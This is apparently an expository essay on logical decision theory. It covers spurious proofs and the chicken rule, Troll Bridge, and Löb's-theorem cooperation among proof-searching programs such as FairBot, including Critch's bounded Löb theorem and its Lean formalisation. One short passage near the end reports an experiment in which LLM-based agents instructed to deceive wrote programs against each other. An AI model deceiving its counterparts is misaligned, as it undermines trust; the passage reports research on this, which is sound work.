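Demski and Garrabrant concede that the example is slightly unfair, because only a proof in favor of $5 can change what the agent does. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each act pays and then take the better act. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first.

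### Short proofs or good outcomes first

A natural order is to check short proofs before long ones. This works in the plain five-and-ten problem, because the agent can prove in a few lines from the text of U that taking $10 pays $10.

It stops working when the world becomes harder to predict. Demski and Garrabrant consider replacing U with a program that provably returns the same payoffs but is harder to analyze. The legitimate proof gets longer, while a spurious proof stays about the same length because it can skip the complicated part.

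*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) shows how this happens. The agent receives a proof from a separate program Q, checks that the proof is valid, and acts on it. Act 1 gives a payoff of 5 and anything else gives 10. Q searches only for a proof of X, the sentence "if the agent takes act 1, the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent accepts it and takes act 1, and that makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent takes act 1 and gets 5 instead of 10, even though the proof it checked is valid.

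Q is malicious, but Slepnev argues that a harmless-looking design can do the same by accident. Suppose U runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof that act 2 is best has to follow that calculation. The spurious proof for act 1 does not, because it concerns a case in which the calculation does not run. A search that starts with the acts likely to have short proofs may then settle on act 1. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same search may correctly choose act 1, but for a spurious reason.

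Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches in a different order, going through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, the agent checks whether any act provably leads to it, and takes the first act that does. If no act provably leads to any of the outcomes, it takes a default act. They place no limit on proof length, so the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence has a proof.

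In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first searches for a proof that taking one of the bills pays 10. If there were a proof that taking the $5 bill pays 10, the agent would take that bill and receive 5, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. There is a proof that taking the $10 bill pays 10, so the agent takes that bill.

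Searching from the highest payoff down works because the agent acts only on proofs whose promised payoff it then receives. If a proof overvalues an act, the agent takes the act, so the "if" part of the proved statement comes true and the promised payoff must follow. A proof that undervalues an act can lead the agent to reject it, which makes the proved statement vacuously true. The agent never reaches the spurious proof that $10 pays nothing, because it checks higher payoffs first.

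A limit on proof length can make the agent take the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill. Suppose the world runs a calculation before it pays the $10, and the calculation is so long that no proof about its result fits within the limit. The agent searches for a proof that some action pays 10 and finds none. It then searches for a proof that some action pays 5, finds one for taking the $5 bill, and takes it. The agent has no misleading belief about the $10 bill. The proof it needs is just too long, so a higher limit would fix the problem.

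| Search | Plain five-and-ten | $10 paid only after a long calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Short proofs first | Takes $10 | May take $5 because of a spurious proof |
| Best outcomes first, no limit | Takes $10 | Takes $10 |
| Best outcomes first, short limit | Takes $10 | Takes $5 because no proof about $10 fits |

An agent with a finite time limit can also look for proofs that an act pays *at least* some amount and take the act with the highest proved minimum, as in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012). A spurious proof that taking $10 pays at least $0 does no harm, because the agent replaces that minimum when it proves that taking $10 pays at least $10. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is guaranteed the million if its time limit is long enough for it to find a proof that one-boxing pays at least that much.

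### What the agent knows about its own search

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) works out exactly which search orders are safe for a class of simple agents. These agents have an oracle for provability, so the budget doesn't matter. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether the act provably leads to each one, and stores the first payoff for which the answer is yes. Once it has stored a payoff for every act, it takes the act with the highest payoff.

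Suppose the agent's first question about the $10 bill is whether it pays 0, and its first question about the $5 bill is whether it pays 5. The spurious argument then takes this form:

1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the $10, and so also provable that taking the $10 pays 0.
3. The agent asks about 0 first, so it stores 0 for the $10 bill.
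4. It stores 5 for the $5 bill, which really does pay 5. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
5. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, it does take the $5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

Step 3 needs information about the order of the search, so the agent's trouble comes from knowing how it searches. There may be both a proof that the $10 bill pays 0 and a proof that it pays 10, and the agent's choice depends on which it finds first. If such a step were always allowed, a matching argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

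Benson-Tilsen proves that the final choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff the agent asks about for each act. The rest of the order makes no difference. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs and ties going to the $10 bill, the theorem gives these results:

| First payoff checked for $5 | First payoff checked for $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
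| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| Any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

Most of these orders happen to work here, but a designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance needs an order that works in every case. Benson-Tilsen shows that only one kind does. For each act, the agent must first ask whether it yields the highest possible payoff, or an impossible one such as infinity if there is no highest. Peano arithmetic could prove that an act yields infinity only if it could also prove that the agent does not take it. But the agent would then prefer such an act to all others and take it, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent goes on to store the real payoffs.

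### The chicken rule

The question about infinity is a disguised form of a rule that Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2011, and that Slepnev built into the agent with a halting oracle:

1. If it is provable that A does not return some act, return that act at once.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for every act.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers drive toward each other and each waits for the other to swerve. Nesov's own wording was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

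In Newcomb's problem, the text of U is enough to prove the true payoffs, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Suppose there were also a spurious proof that taking one box pays $42. Since one act can't lead to two payoffs, the two proofs about taking one box would together show that the agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such spurious proof, and the agent takes one box and gets the million.

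The rule works by ensuring that Peano arithmetic cannot prove of any act that the agent won't take it. The agent's proofs can therefore no longer refute the assumption "I take the $10." A is still deterministic, and someone who reasons in a stronger system, or who assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, can work out what it will do.

Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, because taking any act with probability zero may raise that probability only to an infinitely small value.

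The rule also commits the agent to take any action, however disastrous, that the system proves the agent will not take, so the rule is safe only if the system is sound.

An agent with a finite budget can check only for proofs up to some length. If a spurious proof and an honest proof about the same act each fit within N symbols, joining them gives a proof, a little over 2N symbols long, that the agent won't take that act. The chicken check therefore has to cover proofs of at least that length to be sure of catching this one. Slepnev preferred the oracle partly because any length limit is a "magic constant" that doesn't come from the description of the world.

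### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats agents with the chicken rule, and Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* gives it a story. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the basic version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

- 0 if the agent stays
- +10 if it crosses and Peano arithmetic is consistent
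- −10 if it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent

Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a program that crossed without any reasoning would collect +10. The agent in the problem searches from the best outcome down and takes the act with the highest provable payoff. This design avoids the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

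1. Suppose that X is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Staying provably pays 0, so the agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing pays +10 or 0.
3. Peano arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. From this it can prove anything about crossing, including that crossing pays +10. The agent acts on a proof of +10 if there is one, and Peano arithmetic can verify this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
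5. Peano arithmetic has now contradicted itself. That is the troll's condition, so the bridge blows up and the payoff is −10.
6. So if X is provable, X is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent therefore proves that crossing pays −10, compares this with 0, and stays. No budget is involved, because the search is unlimited.

Limiting the length of proofs does not help either. Eisenstat's earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, tests the idea that the real consequences of an act are those with the shorter proofs. Its agent takes the risky act only if it finds a proof, at most n symbols long, that the act pays 10. The length of the proof that the act pays 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. No proof that the act pays 10 can fit within n symbols, because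 the agent would act on it. So when n is reasonably large, the agent can find a proof that the act pays 0 but not one that it pays 10.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski objects to the proof-based agent's reason for staying off the bridge. He doesn't fault the decision itself, because the agent acts only on what it can prove, and by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

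A commenter on the essay replied that the reasoning sounds sane in ordinary words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and I had better not cross. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept the further consequence that the agent's act in a sense controls whether arithmetic is consistent.

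Demski's answer uses a chess player who sees a way to sacrifice the queen and force checkmate in four moves. The player thinks, "Only poor players expose their queen. A poor player would bungle the checkmate, so if I expose my queen, I will bungle it." Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to treat a bad-looking move as a sign that you are playing badly today, but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because of the mistakes you expect to make after it. It is harder to say whether the agent at the bridge reasons in this circular way, and Demski allowed that the proof-based agent may be closer to the reasonable case.

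The argument against the agent is stronger in a version with probabilities. This agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. Its chicken rule makes it take any act it gives probability zero. Otherwise, it takes the act with the highest expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10. Then the expected payoff of crossing is −10, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem turns this reasoning into a proof that crossing pays −10, so the agent again stays.

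This agent could have taken a calculated risk. If the loss is cut from 10 to 0.000001 and the gain stays at 10, crossing is worthwhile unless the agent is more than about 99.99999 percent sure that the troll will blow up the bridge. The agent still refuses to cross, because the proof makes it certain that the troll will do so, whatever odds it assigned beforehand. That looks to me like an outright error, and Demski rests the case on this version of the problem.

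One commenter objected that an agent unsure of its logic can cross without a proof if its estimate is good enough. Demski replied that once such an agent finds the argument from Löb's theorem, it becomes certain of the conclusion and loses the doubt that would have let it cross. According to Demski, even an agent that learns from repeated crossings can collect +10 for a long time, then discover the proof and stop.

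The dispute resembles an old one about EDT. In the "smoking lesion" problem, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Critics say that EDT wrongly advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In the bridge problem, an inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, and crossing is the evidence for it. Another commenter argued, as a causal theorist would, that an observer who sees this agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the observer's inference to decide what to do.

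### Budget, search order and the meaning of "if"

A budget that is too small explains the failure only when the genuine proof does not fit within it. Spurious proofs also mislead agents with an oracle, and Demski and Garrabrant's agent is misled by one only when it has enough time. The order of the search matters more than the budget. If the world responds only to the agent's act, the agent can make spurious proofs harmless just by asking about the best payoffs first.

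But that protection covers only the agent's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same best-first search to a different program, which always returns "Low". The acts High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. The search may therefore select Med as the best act, although High has a higher payoff. This can happen even with no limit on the proofs and with the good search order. An agent choosing for itself would reveal a wrong payoff by taking the act it found, but the program here returns "Low" whatever the search finds. The error comes from using logical implication to express what would happen.

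Benson-Tilsen notes that in simple worlds, instead of using implication, the agent could ask what value U gives *any* program that returns a given act. Some program does take the $10, so the question has a real answer and spurious proofs disappear. But UDT was meant for agents that recognize copies of themselves. If a twin's program is written separately into the world, replacing the agent with another program doesn't change the twin. In the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would then treat the other player's choice as fixed and defect, as CDT recommends.

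In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes a middle course. The agent keeps a separate estimate of each act's payoff, which a proof about the act does not automatically override. The estimate has to match the result whenever the agent actually takes the act, so experience can correct it. At the bridge, an agent that expects +10 from crossing could still expect it while supposing that X is provable. It would then cross under that supposition, and the argument for X would fail, because it assumes that only a proof of a better payoff, or the chicken rule, could make the agent cross.

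Demski also argues that these estimates should agree with ordinary conditional expectations in situations that actually arise, since otherwise someone could sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The two would differ only in hypothetical cases such as the one inside the proof. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that guarantees this.

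## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

Löb's theorem leads the agent in Troll Bridge to turn down a good bet, but it can help both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code.

In this version of the game, two authors each submit a program. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a single move, cooperate or defect. The payoffs are the same as in the twins' dilemma: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. Unlike the twins, the two programs may differ.

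In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium, the usual solution concept for such games. It is a pair of programs in which neither author could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each. So do two copy-matching programs, which cooperate if the opponent's text is identical to their own and otherwise defect. They get 2 each. If an author replaces one of them with any other program, the remaining one defects, and that author gets at most 1.

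This kind of cooperation is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one of the programs makes both defect, although the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two programs that implement the same strategy in different programming languages also defect against each other.

### Two FairBots with no budget

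FairBot bases its choice on what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do to each other. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, and so does mutual defection, since each would defect if there were no proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". *Math for AI safety* gives essentially this argument:

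1. Suppose P is provable. Then each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, so P is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 and 2, because they follow from the text of the two programs. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because a proof of defection does not make FairBot defect. It defects only when its search fails.

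Nobody could run these FairBots, because a FairBot has to establish that no proof of any length exists before it defects, and no program can do that for every sentence.

### Why a budget seems to prevent cooperation

A FairBot with budget k searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If k is very small, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that its opponent cooperates is longer than k symbols.

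Two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough, even though both seem bound to exhaust their budgets and defect. Neither cooperates without a proof that the other will, so each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. A proof that followed one of these searches step by step would be far longer than k symbols, since the search covers every string of up to k symbols. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. Everyone either predicted mutual defection or reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example by assuming that the programs would cooperate because both would be better off.

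In an earlier blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch stated the doubt in terms of Löb's theorem. The theorem requires a proof of "if P has a proof of any length, then P". The code of a FairBot with a limited budget guarantees only "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P". If the shortest proof of P were longer than k symbols, FairBot would miss it and defect. Critch compared this to Hilbert's hotel, which has infinitely many rooms and can take another guest even when full. No finite hotel can do this, and cooperation between FairBots might likewise be possible only for unlimited reasoners.

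### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch resolved the doubt in the 2016 preprint by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem concerns a sentence p(k) for each number k, and a limit f(k) on the length of proofs. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)". Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

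The theorem has several conditions:

- The proof system can express everything that a program can compute.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations, so that a long expression needs to appear only once.
- If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that it has one, using at most E(n) symbols. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems.
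- The limit f(k) grows faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k.

The proof is easiest to follow when f(k) = k and E(n) is a fixed multiple of n. It uses a self-referential sentence S(k), which amounts to "if S(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)".

1. Suppose S(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. Then the system can also prove that it has one, and this second proof is at most a fixed multiple of √k symbols long.
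2. Given what S(k) states, the two proofs combine into a proof of p(k). Its length is at most a multiple of √k plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k when k is large.
3. So p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k). This is what S(k) states, so the system has now proved S(k) for all large k at once.
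5. That general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to one particular k takes a few more lines, which cost roughly log k symbols because they have to write out k. For large k, the total is less than √k.
6. So S(k) does have a proof of at most √k symbols, and p(k) follows by steps 1 to 3.

Step 5 shows why the doubt about the regress is mistaken. The proof makes one general argument about searches with any budget, then substitutes the specific budget, so it doesn't need to trace any program's search. A budget of 10^100 symbols takes only 333 binary digits to write, so a larger budget gives FairBot vastly more room while barely lengthening the proof it needs.

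For two copies of FairBot, p(k) is the sentence "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". If this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The theorem's assumption therefore holds, and both copies cooperate once k passes the threshold.

The programs can differ in both code and budget. A proof about an opponent has to mention the opponent's text, which may be long, so Critch gives each program extra budget that depends on the text's length. A program is fair if it cooperates whenever a proof within this extended budget shows that its opponent cooperates. For any two families of fair programs, Critch derives a budget threshold and shows that every pair cooperates when both budgets exceed it.

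Critch sees a difficulty here for CDT. No program can earn 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent does too. But suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so under CDT, printing "defect" would seem to earn 3 instead of 2. A causal theorist can agree that FairBot is a good program to submit, since the submitted text affects how the opponent responds. The conflict is then between the best program to submit and the best answer for it to print. Newcomb's problem has a similar conflict between a disposition to take one box and the act itself. The conflict between program and answer remains when both programs have finite budgets.

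### Self-fulfilling defection

IndignationBot defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Otherwise, it cooperates. When the opponent always cooperates, it is hard to see how such a proof could exist. Let P now be the sentence "IndignationBot defects against this opponent".

1. Suppose P has a proof that is comfortably shorter than the budget.
2. Then "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects" also has a proof within the budget, because the "if" part is provably false.
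3. IndignationBot finds that proof and defects, so P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem in its bounded form, P is provable when the budget is large enough, and IndignationBot defects.

The proof is spurious in the same way as the one that makes an agent take $5 instead of $10. The opponent's behavior plays no part in the argument, so IndignationBot defects against everyone. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch reported that this also happens with finite budgets and concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness". Critch also suspected that similar effects could arise outside formal logic, such as in neural networks built for abstract reasoning, but had no formal version of that claim.

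Even specialists can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues later gave an example in which DIMCID, a program with IndignationBot's rule, cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) refuted the example by proving that DIMCID defects against every program once its budget is large enough.

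CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks more generous than FairBot because it defects only if it finds a proof, within its budget, that the opponent defects against it. Critch and colleagues use it to show how much the budget can matter. With a budget of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short. With a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

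Two CupodBots with large budgets both defect. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, and by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. So CupodBot, despite cooperating by default, gets a payoff of 1 against its copy, less than the 2 that FairBot gets against its own copy despite defecting by default.

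### Objections to the bounded theorem

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (July 2016), Stevens objected to the way Critch's preprint applied the theorem to FairBot. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers, each bigger than every ordinary number. A reasoner that relies on these axioms can't tell which structure it is describing. Stevens worried that the threshold might be a non-standard number. The theorem would then cover only FairBots with budgets that look infinite to us, and every FairBot that anyone could run might still defect. Stevens allowed that the theorem and its proof might be correct.

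The next version of the preprint still stated that there is a threshold above which the system proves p(k). A mathematician makes this claim about ordinary numbers from outside the system. In the proof, the threshold is a point after which one length, such as √k, stays greater than another, such as a multiple of log k. Stevens's objection therefore seems to fail if the rest of the proof is right. It would succeed against a weaker theorem, in which the system proves only that some threshold exists.

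Critch published the result in a logic journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). According to Duclaux and colleagues, the published proof assumes that the system can check a proof using a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. The preprint allowed that number to grow faster, through the function E.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. The model was checking one of a list of open problems that Lionel Levine, who wrote *Math for AI safety*, had asked it to audit. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. The "repaired" argument for cooperation mentioned in *Math for AI safety* appears to be the corrected argument for FairBot.

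Levine does not say which step failed, but asks anyone calculating a threshold to establish an "internal domination" first. The missing requirement seems to be that the system itself can prove that f(k) eventually stays above certain other lengths. The preprint's hypothesis requires only that this be true, and a system may be unable to prove a true fact of this kind about two computable functions. The inequality would then hold for all large ordinary numbers but fail for some non-standard ones, so Stevens may have been roughly right about where the problem was. For FairBot, the main comparison is between k and multiples of log k, which arithmetic can handle easily, so the correction probably does little to weaken the result about cooperation.

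### A machine-checked proof system

Duclaux and colleagues removed the need for unproved efficiency assumptions by choosing a specific proof system and checking the results by computer. Their system is Peano arithmetic with two added constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an added axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

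This symmetry let them answer a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, namely what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same budget. (They call FairBot "DupocBot".) The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any proof in the system and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of Peano arithmetic don't mention the constants, and the extra axiom still holds after the exchange. The result is a proof of the mirror-image sentence, with exactly the same length.
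2. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's program gives CupodBot.
3. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects against it. These sentences are mirror images, so both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. FairBot would then have proved something false, which a sound system does not allow.
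5. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects by default and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

The result holds for every budget, but it depends on the exact symmetry between the two actions. If a system has slightly shorter proofs for facts about one action than for facts about the other, one search might succeed and the other fail, so the argument doesn't settle that case.

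The outcomes so far are:

| Match | Outcome | Payoffs | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and an unconditional defector | Both defect | 1 and 1 | All |
| FairBot and an unconditional cooperator | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | Large enough |
| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | Large enough |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect | 1 and 1 | Large enough |
| IndignationBot and an unconditional cooperator | IndignationBot defects, the other cooperates | 3 and 0 | Large enough |
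| FairBot and CupodBot | FairBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | 3 and 0 | All |

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that uses a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every step. The group's earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs in Lean. An automated pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of them play. That project used a specially designed proof calculus, while the newer work builds on full Peano arithmetic.

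The newer work is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library still has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, proves Critch's assumption that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound than Critch's, under which the work may grow as the 16th power of the proof's length. This bound is still enough for FairBot, because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is eventually much smaller than k. In this system, mutual cooperation between FairBots therefore no longer depends on any assumption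 about efficiency.

### Outcomes that depend on unknown proof lengths

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens in 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match against itself. The other nine depend on an open question about proof lengths. In each, some program would have to prove that another's search fails.

A proof of this kind may be longer than the failed search allowed. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the program defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does. The program is designed to do the opposite of what it proves about itself, just as the contrarian chooser does the opposite of what is forecast.

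One of the undecided pairings is between FairBot and a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's. FairBot isn't CupodBot, so this program fails to find a proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove within k symbols that a search with budget k fails. Both programs cooperate if such a proof exists within that limit; otherwise FairBot defects while the other program cooperates.

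Nobody knows whether the system can prove, in roughly n symbols, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. For any particular n, it could prove this by going through all of those proofs, but that would take an enormous number of symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. If any of the proofs missing from the nine pairings fits into its budget, then roughly n symbols are enough.

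The same problem affects PrudentBot, an attempt to improve on FairBot. FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although it could defect against them and get 3. PrudentBot defects against them, because it cooperates only if it proves that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. When the opponent chooses by searching for proofs, PrudentBot can establish the second condition only by proving that the opponent's search fails.

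| Match | If the missing proofs fit | If they do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot and CupodBot | Both defect | PrudentBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |

In the version without budgets, PrudentBot runs the extra check in a stronger proof system that can assume Peano arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues note that a stronger system no longer solves the problem when there are budgets. A designer can then only allow longer proofs. Two FairBots can cooperate without this problem because neither has to prove that a search fails.

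### How large the budget must be

Nobody has calculated a budget large enough for two FairBots to cooperate. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might have to be, given a proof of its assumption that is k symbols long. A polynomial bound on that length, with explicit constants, would allow a working budget to be set. Levine suggests first running a bounded proof search for two simple agents in a weak proof system and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

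In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a sentence about FairBot has to include a description of its program. A search limited to proofs shorter than that description therefore cannot prove anything about FairBot.

FairBot's plain search could not reach even a modest threshold. Critch and colleagues' agents try every string in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 64 characters gives about 10^1806 strings of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues expect the same results for programs that guide their search with heuristics, as practical theorem provers do. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search computationally impractical, and prove theorems about what their programs do instead of running them. The theory therefore covers limits on proof length, and no one has yet shown that FairBots can cooperate within a realistic amount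 of time.

### Simulation instead of proof

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld published a way around this in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the program in a few lines of Python.

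When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation of its own. Every program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. The chain has 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. Unlike FairBot, each program contains an instruction to cooperate without checking what the other will do.

An opponent gains nothing by defecting if ε is small. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q when it faces this program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used here, the opponent's expected payoff is

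1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

For any ε below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff is highest when q is 1, where it equals 2. With ε at 0.01, an unconditional defector gets 1.02. Two of these programs are therefore in program equilibrium, and their cooperation doesn't depend on how their authors wrote them. The program works without Löb's theorem, but a defector will exploit it with probability ε, which can never happen to FairBot.

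A smaller ε reduces exploitation but makes chains longer, which increases running time. A strict time limit could cut a chain off, so the program would need a default choice for when that happens. With ε at 0.01, the chance that a chain needs more than 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000.

Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof search. Critch and colleagues replied that proof search can be faster if the program first tries hypotheses that would resolve the circularity between the players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since characterized the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach. According to *Math for AI safety*, supporters of simulation consider it more robust and easier to understand.

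Language models can also read an opponent's code and judge what it will do without a proof or a simulation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model they tried, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent when every name in the code was meaningless. A small model from Mistral improved from 40 to 80 percent when asked to reason step by step. In another experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and rewrote them after seeing the opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive did not earn substantially more than their opponents. The error rates of these models, which were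 current in 2025, would make them much less reliable than FairBot at avoiding exploitation, but they could give an answer about every program they read.

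## When more computing power leaves an agent worse off

In a version of Newcomb's problem known as "agent simulates predictor", extra computing power costs an agent $999,000, although it ought to be harmless because the agent can ignore anything it works out. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described the problem, and Slepnev applied it to proof-searching agents in a May 2011 post.

The boxes hold the usual prizes. The chooser has the predictor's program and enough time to run it to the end. The predictor can't run the chooser's program, but it can reason about it in general terms, much as a programmer can tell that a sorting program will put any list in order without following every step. The result is as follows:

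1. The chooser runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so the chooser takes both.
3. The predictor can't repeat the calculation in step 1, but it can see that this chooser will take both boxes whatever the calculation shows.
4. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the chooser gets $1,000.

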